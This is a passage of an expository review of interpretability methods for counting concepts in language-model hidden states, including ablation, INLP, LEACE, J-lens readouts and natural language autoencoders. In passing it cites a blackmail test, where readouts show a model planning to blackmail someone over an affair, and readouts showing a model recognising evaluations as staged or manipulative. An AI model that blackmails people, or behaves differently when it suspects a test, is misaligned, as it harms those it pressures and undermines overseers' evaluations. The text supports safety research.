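In the earlier example, a single idea, deceit, lies halfway between "fake" and "fraud". Removing the unique part of either token lowers the deceit score by only 10 percent, because the other token's vector captures the remaining 90 percent. Removing both vectors lowers the score to zero. A large effect from joint removal, despite little effect from each removal alone, is characteristic of redundancy.

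A simple formula measures this:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

Here are three invented cases, with effects given as the fall in accuracy in percentage points:

| Case | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either copy is enough | 0 | 0 | 60 | +60 |
| Each contributes separately | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Either edit removes the same content | 60 | 60 | 60 | −60 |

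Wang and Reid found an effect that appeared only when they removed more directions. They edited only the second of Ouro's four passes, on 42 questions that the model normally answered correctly. Removing the direction for the concept in the question changed none of the answers, but removing the ten J-lens vectors that best reconstructed each state left only six correct. Removing ten random token vectors on the second, third and fourth passes left 37 correct.

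They attribute the difference to the later passes, which can rebuild one missing direction but not all ten. Swaps show this rebuilding more directly. Swapping on the second pass alone succeeded in 21 percent of trials, compared with 38 percent when they repeated the swap on the later passes. In the failed trials, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 by the end of the second pass but fell to 44 by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place.

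Clamping repeats an edit at all later layers, which prevents the model from restoring the concept along the edited direction. When Wang and Reid removed the single direction on each of the last three passes, 30 of the 42 answers survived. Restoration therefore can't be the only reason that removing one direction has a limited effect.

The ten vectors may not all be facets of one idea, because they were chosen to best reconstruct the state and could have included unrelated concepts or even the answer. Removing the answer's own direction on the last three passes left only eight answers correct. The control matched the number of directions but may have changed the state less, since random tokens probably account for less of it. In Qwen, which uses each layer once, 72 percent of answers survived the edit to one direction and 64 percent survived the edit to ten, a much smaller difference.

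Ablation can also leave part of a concept in place because the concept's vector is inaccurate. Nanda expects ablation along a J-lens vector to remove only a fraction of the concept. If the model's true direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the vector, ablation leaves 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent, of the concept's score. Subtracting more than the full projection removes more of the concept, but it also moves the state further in the direction of the vector's error.

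*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgements, found two directions in a model. Steering along them changed the model's judgements, but removing them had almost no selective effect. The paper suggests that several circuits encode the same information, so it treats the directions as sufficient to change the judgements but not necessary for them.

The same study tests independence by making the two edits in both orders, at layers 5 and 10. The average difference between the two orders was 0.719, compared with 0.915 for random pairs of directions. This is weak evidence for the independent pathways the paper infers, since about 8 percent of the random pairs depended even less on order. More fundamentally, two copies of the same edit give identical results in either order, so we would expect a small difference whether the edits change one idea or two.

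### Why the number of erased directions isn't a count of concepts

If one concept can occupy several directions, we could try to count them by removing directions until the concept is gone. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced a method that removes directions this way, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to detect a property, projects out the classifier's direction, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier does better than chance.

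Amnesic probing uses INLP to remove a property from a model's hidden states, then checks whether the model's performance suffers. But INLP can remove far more directions than necessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues removed gender from word vectors with a single projection along the difference of means, while INLP needed 10 to 15 projections. When they followed the single projection with random ones, they reproduced INLP's other effects on the vectors.

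In the earlier example of fraud and legal jargon, fraud adds (1, 0) to the state, but the first classifier finds the direction (0.8, −0.6). After INLP projects out that direction, the average state with fraud still differs from the average state without it by (0.36, 0.48). A second classifier can use this difference, so INLP also removes the only remaining dimension, which erases the jargon too. Projecting out the original difference between the averages, (1, 0), erases fraud in one step and keeps the jargon.

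The excess can be enormous in practice. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, removed information about each word's grammatical role from BERT, an early language model. There were 41 roles. They then measured how often BERT predicted the right word, which it did 94.1 percent of the time before any edit:

| Method | Projections | Accuracy after removing grammatical role | Accuracy after the same number of random projections |
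|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

The random projections did more damage than INLP, so the INLP result is not evidence that BERT relied on grammatical role. Mean projection and LEACE did more damage than their random controls. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the model the correct grammatical labels after erasing the information about grammatical role. Accuracy recovered to about 97 percent with mean projection and LEACE, compared with 87 percent with INLP, which suggests that INLP had also destroyed other information.

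LEACE calculates its edit directly instead of training a series of classifiers. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can detect a property, in the sense of beating a constant guess, exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. The formula for the smallest edit that achieves this is

h ← h − W⁺·P·W·(h − μ)

Here μ is the average state, and W rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part correlated with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from the original state. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that erasure by simple projection is a special case of LEACE for states that already have an average of zero and vary equally and independently in every dimension.

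The number of directions an erasure method removes depends on the labels, so even an efficient method doesn't count concepts. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) explains that LEACE removes at most K − 1 directions when the labels have K classes. If a researcher labels texts as Spanish or not Spanish, LEACE removes one direction. If the labels distinguish 30 languages, it can remove 29 from the same model. In the method of *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the researcher chooses the number, and removing more directions erases the concept more completely but loses more of the other information.

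One direction can also cover several concepts. A difference of means mixes concepts that occur together, such as fraud and secrecy, so projecting out that one direction can remove some of each.

### Side effects of an edit

An edit can fail by leaving some of its target in place or by changing something else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems with separate probes that had played no part in the edit. Completeness is how close the target's new value comes to the intended one, and selectivity is how little the other property changes. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.) Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability combines them:

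reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy" and not with "keys". The target was the number of the subject, and the other property was the number of the nearby noun. These are results from the final layer:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
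|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | changes singular to plural or the reverse | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | the same, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | removes the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the gap between their scores comes from how each method uses them to edit the hidden state. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because it creates a state that no sentence could produce. "Boy" can become "boys", but every English noun in that position is either singular or plural. The probes were not trained on such states either, which may have lowered INLP's score. This favours replacing a concept over deleting it, for instance by swapping "fake" for "genuine" and checking whether the answer about cheating stays the same.

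Studies of image generators have found similar side effects from removing a concept from the model itself. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) distinguishes damage to neighbouring concepts from the return of the erased concept when a prompt mentions its usual context, such as "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack". It tests for both with prompts that name the concept, prompts that only suggest it, prompts about its neighbours, and unrelated controls. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), erasure worked on the target and its close neighbours but often missed more distant variants that it should have removed. With two of the better methods, accuracy on the concepts that should have disappeared was still 23 to 25 percent.

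The same four kinds of prompt would help show whether an edit to a language model's concept of "fake" was too narrow or too broad. If the model still calls the invoice forged when the prompt only implies it, the edit has left some of the concept in place. If the model also stops recognising fraud that involves nothing fake, the edit has removed too much.

A method called SPLINCE builds the second requirement into the edit. It removes the covariance between the hidden states and one property while preserving their covariance with another, according to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026). One could use it to erase "fake" and keep "fraud", then do the reverse. But this works only if the data contain texts that fit one label and not the other, since otherwise both labels have the same covariance with the hidden states.

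## What single-token readouts break up or miss

The J-lens has vectors only for tokens in the model's vocabulary, so a count of active vectors depends partly on how each concept is split into tokens. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "prompt injection", which appears in readouts as two entries, "prompt" and "injection". In the blackmail test, the J-lens showed only the fragments "black" and "ext", and a reader could easily take "black" for a colour. A list of tokens also leaves out contents that no word or phrase names, and contents that consist of relations between concepts.

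### Names of several tokens

Adding the vectors of the fragments doesn't solve the problem. The sum is the same for "black hole" and "hole black", and "black" also begins "black coffee". Extending the J-lens to whole phrases is awkward too, because the probability of producing a phrase depends on the model having already produced its first token.

Gurnee and colleagues worked around this with a method called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that end just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the ends of those passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and corrected for the directions in which states vary most. This gave them a probe for "about to say this word", however many tokens the word has. On 126 two-step questions, the J-lens found the intermediate concept much less often as the concept's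 name grew from one token to four, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swapping the template-lens vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" did not.

The template lens has two drawbacks for counting concepts. Someone must choose its vocabulary in advance, and, like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate concept.

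*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* introduces a method, Concept Lens, that needs no list of phrases. It works in five steps:

1. Take tokens from several parts of the J-lens ranking as possible first tokens.
2. Show the model the original prompt with one of these tokens, and let it complete the phrase. "Black" might become "black hole".
3. Put each candidate phrase into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France.
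4. Record the hidden states during the sentence about Paris, subtract their usual values, and average the rest. The sentence never changes, so the differences come from the candidate.
5. Compare the resulting vector with the original hidden state.

The comparison in the last step uses the lens:

score(C) = m · (u · q), with q = norm(J·h)

Here h is the original hidden state, and u is norm(J·v) scaled to length 1, where v is the candidate's vector. The constant m puts phrases on the same scale as single tokens, so "black hole" and "black" can be ranked together.

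The second step relies on the prompt, so a plausible candidate is not evidence about the hidden state. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the target phrase 89.9 percent of the time. The score is separate from this guess and does depend on the hidden state. Replacing only the hidden state with one from a different question, while keeping the candidates fixed, shifted the ranking towards the other question's concept.

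### How well the longer readouts work

The benchmark has 2,400 incomplete sentences in 1,200 pairs. Each requires the model to work out an unnamed concept of two to four tokens. One example describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model has to infer "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon". A method succeeds if it ranks the concept in its top ten at any workspace layer. These are averages over five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters:

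| Method | Target among the candidates | Target in the top ten | Top ten when researchers supply the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with the J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with the R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

Most failures occur because the method never proposes the right phrase. The same problem explains much of the template lens's disadvantage, since its list of 38,400 concepts contained only a quarter of the targets. Some misses may not be errors in the method, because a model can answer a question without representing the concept the question's author had in mind.

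The plain J-lens isn't in the table because it has no score for a complete phrase. The nearest comparison uses 500 words that are single tokens in all five models. Each word was split in two, such as "air" and "port", to test whether the J-lens vector of the whole word could be recovered from the pieces. Concept Lens picked the right vector out of 500 in 98.0 to 99.8 percent of cases. Using the first piece alone gave the right vector in 29.0 to 58.2 percent of cases, and averaging both pieces did so in 23.4 to 66.8 percent. This is good evidence that the method can reassemble a split word, although ordinary words are easier to check than phrases with no vector of their own.

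Reading out phrases can keep a concept like "black hole" whole, but the count can still be wrong. If "black hole" and "black" both rank highly, they count as two concepts unless someone removes the fragment. A phrase can also contain more than one idea. When Llama-3.1-8B read a puzzle with inconsistent clues, Concept Lens showed "contradiction between the statements". That could be a single assessment, or the model might represent the contradiction separately from the statements.

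Synonyms become a problem again when a readout can use any phrase. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model, the oracle lens, to propose phrases whose vectors together rebuild a hidden state. On the blackmail transcript, its phrases included "blackmail him by revealing", "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". These describe the plan far more clearly than "black" does, but they look like three descriptions of one plan. The researchers fixed the number of phrases at ten, so the length of the list can't be used to count active concepts.

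### Content outside the J-space

Some content has no short name. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the decomposition included the token "doubled", and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70. Adding seven has no such word and never appeared as a named item. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may represent it as one operation that the J-lens can't name. The first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, since swapping the vectors for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer. A count of the operations in this readout would therefore include the doubling but miss both additions.

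In the earlier experiment that split concept vectors, the J-space part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, so most of the variance lay outside it. Swapping the J-space part put the new item in Claude's top five outputs on 59 percent of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector did so on 5 percent, and swapping single-token J-lens vectors did so on 88 percent.

Even the 5 percent seems to depend on the J-space. Later layers might use the rest of the vector to recompute the concept and add it to the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by repeating the swap while holding the relevant J-lens weights at their original values in every layer, and the effect of the rest of the vector fell to zero.

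This is strong evidence that the contents Claude can name pass through the J-space, so counting J-lens vectors is a suitable approach if the aim is to count reportable contents. But the percentages compare edits of equal size, and the two parts naturally differ in size. If the J-space part holds 6.5 percent of the variance, the remainder is about 3.8 times as long (√(93.5/6.5)), so equalising them greatly strengthens the J-space part relative to the remainder. The test also measured only naming, which is the basis for defining J-lens vectors. It doesn't establish what the other 93 percent does in tasks that don't require the model to name anything.

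Gurnee and colleagues built separate probes for programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, and removed the J-space part from each probe's direction. A sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. When they asked the model to imagine that a sentence was in the past tense, "past" rose in the readout, while the probe hardly moved.

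The model also uses properties such as dialect without naming them. It continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", although the name of the dialect appeared at few or no positions in the readout. If an idea is any content a model can hold or change as a unit, tense and dialect may qualify, and a token count would then be too low. If only content the model can report qualifies, leaving them out of the count isn't an error.

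### Who did what to whom

A readout with "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" fits both a red cube beside a blue ball and a blue cube beside a red ball. The four tokens might express four separate ideas, two objects or one scene. Distinguishing these possibilities requires knowing which attributes belong together, a problem researchers call binding. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the J-space as a flat collection of concepts and may miss such structure.

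*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested one sort of binding, between people and their roles in an event. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" contain the same words but assign the roles differently. Word order alone could reveal the roles, so each set of four sentences also included the passive versions, such as "The lawyer was treated by the doctor". The main experiment used 2,400 sentences for each of three open models, with three pairs of people and four kinds of sentence.

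The researchers then trained linear probes to say whether a person was the one acting or the one acted on. The probes read either the full hidden state at the end of the sentence, its J-space part (up to 16 vectors), everything outside that part, or 16 random dimensions. Guessing would be right half the time:

| What the probe read | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
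| Everything outside the J-space part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| 16 random dimensions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The models clearly contain information about roles, and removing the J-space part barely hurts the probe's performance. A probe on the J-space part alone does slightly worse than one on random dimensions. More flexible probes didn't reverse that order. The comparison is a little uneven because the random dimensions are the same for every sentence, while the decomposition can use a different 16 vectors each time. A signal that moves between vectors may be harder to read with a simple probe.

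The high scores also come from pairs of people that the probe had seen in training. On new pairs, every source, including the full hidden state, scored below chance at the end of the sentence. At the person's own token, the full state scored above chance on new pairs, at 59 to 64 percent, while the J-space part stayed at 51 to 52 percent. The J-space result therefore holds in both places, but the general notion of "the one who acts" is harder to find than the first row suggests.

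Edits to the hidden state gave less uniform results. In the two Gemma models, pushing the state along a fitted role direction changed how readily the model named a person as the one who acted, but it did not change the effect of the sentence's actual roles on the answer any more than control pushes did. That could mean the direction has nothing to do with binding, or that an edit at one layer and one token is too weak. Dawlah and colleagues checked their editing method by swapping one person for another, and the swap barely worked in any of the three models.

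Removing J-lens directions did affect binding in Gemma-3-27B-IT. Removing the ten most active at the person's token cut accuracy on roles from 99 to 74 percent, while accuracy on a question comparing the people's professions stayed at 92 percent. Removing random directions did almost no damage. Qwen showed no such effect, and in the smaller Gemma model accuracy fell on both questions, so the drop there is weak evidence about roles in particular. The J-space may help some models use roles even if a probe can't read the roles from it.

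The main consequence for a count is that the same tokens can stand for different numbers of ideas. Dawlah and colleagues give the example of a model that plans to deceive a user and a user who plans to deceive the model. Both plans yield the tokens "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive". If a hidden state represented both plans at once, the list might still contain only these four words, and grouping them as one idea would undercount. The evidence covers people acting on other people, so it doesn't settle whether colours and shapes behave the same way.

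### Readouts in full sentences

A sentence can state the relations that a list omits. In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes, which can produce such sentences. The researcher copies a hidden state from a model's run on the text under study, then gives a language model a second prompt asking it to describe a placeholder. During this second run, the copied state replaces the placeholder's own, and the model writes a description. The method needs little preparation because it relies on what the model can already do.

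Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) add training and a check on the result. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what a hidden state really encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. An NLA instead tests whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the state. One copy of the model, the verbaliser V, turns the state h into text, and another, the reconstructor R, turns the text back into a state. Training reduces the average error:

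error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. At that stage, the reconstructions typically explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the hidden states, and further training raised this to between 60 and 80 percent. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text rather than in a private code that the two copies could have developed.

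In the blackmail test, an NLA description of Claude Opus 4.6 included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A token readout might give "constructed", "scenario", "manipulate" and "fake". The full sentence connects these ideas by identifying the scenario as fake and the model as its target, so someone counting ideas could reasonably treat it as one assessment. Whether NLAs get such roles right is unknown, and Dawlah and colleagues propose running their binding test on NLAs.

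The number of statements in a description doesn't tell us how many concepts are active either. The prompt tells the verbaliser to write four or five snippets about each state, and the summaries used at the start of training followed the same pattern. A state with one concept and a state with ten would both get four or five snippets.

Editing a description of a model's state can show whether the model uses the content described. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit" and changed the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used a reconstructor to turn each version back into a state, and added the difference between the two states to the model's own state. About half the time, the couplet then ended in the new rhyme. Because the edit changed the animal, the food and the rhyme together, it couldn't show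 whether they were separate contents. Changing one clause at a time could, if the reconstructor left the other contents unchanged.

### What the describing model adds

The model that writes the description can add information from its own training. If a hidden state contains only "Paris" and "tower", the description might mention the Eiffel Tower, built of iron in the nineteenth century, and someone counting the concepts in it would include several that were never in the state. Li (2025) points out that this makes it hard to tell whether a description reflects the knowledge of the model under study or of the one describing it.

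*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* cites work on Patchscopes showing that familiar associations can override the information in the copied state. Given a state from a story about a blue banana, for example, the model might describe a yellow one.

NLAs have the same weakness. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a false claim that the text referred to a particular chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and didn't become rarer with training. Claims were more often right when they described broad themes rather than details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once.

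Reconstruction gives only limited protection against false claims. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* observes that the training reward never penalises a false claim as such, since it depends only on whether the reconstructor can use the text. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. A false detail can help the reconstructor if it points to the right topic. For example, naming the wrong Korean chronicle still identifies the topic as Korean history.

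Under the same reward, a real idea can go unmentioned. If an idea accounts for half a percent of a state's variance, leaving it out lowers the reconstruction score by at most about half a percentage point. Such an idea can still affect the model's reports, so a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a complete list of ideas.

### When the methods agree

A token readout, a text description and a probe have different weaknesses, so comparing them helps to decide whether a content belongs in the count at all. Take the idea that a scenario is staged:

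| Token readout | Text description | Probe | What to do with the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | active | include it once |
| absent | present | active | include it, since it may have no single-token name |
| absent | present | inactive | leave it out for now, since the describing model may have added it |
| present | absent | active | include it, since the description may have omitted it |
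| absent | absent | active | check the probe for shortcuts, then consider content that the model can't report, such as tense |

Agreement in the first row is evidence for one idea, not three. It is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because all three methods read the same hidden state and an NLA starts as a copy of the model it describes, so the same mistaken theme could appear in more than one of them.

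A case of language switching shows why disagreements between the NLA and the J-lens can be hard to settle. A user wrote to an early version of Opus 4.6 in English about drinking vodka alone at night, and the model answered in Russian. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no Russian-specific tokens at those positions, so an automated auditor using it concluded that the idea wasn't there. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", which supports the NLA descriptions. But the auditor saw J-lens readouts from only one layer, and another layer might have shown the idea. Testing a probe for Russian speakers at the same early positions would be another way to check.

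Even complete agreement between methods can't determine whether "fake", "test" and "manipulate" are one idea or three, since each method may be describing the same mixture. It helps more to change something and see which readouts change with it. Researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. The J-lens score for "fictional" and "simulation" fell on all eleven, and the share of transcripts in which NLA descriptions mentioned a test fell or stayed the same in each. This supports treating the two words and the longer description as signs of the same recognition. To find out whether "manipulate" belongs with them, one would need a prompt that is obviously a test but doesn't try to manipulate the model. If the words and the description of a test remain but every sign of manipulation disappears, they should be counted as two concepts.
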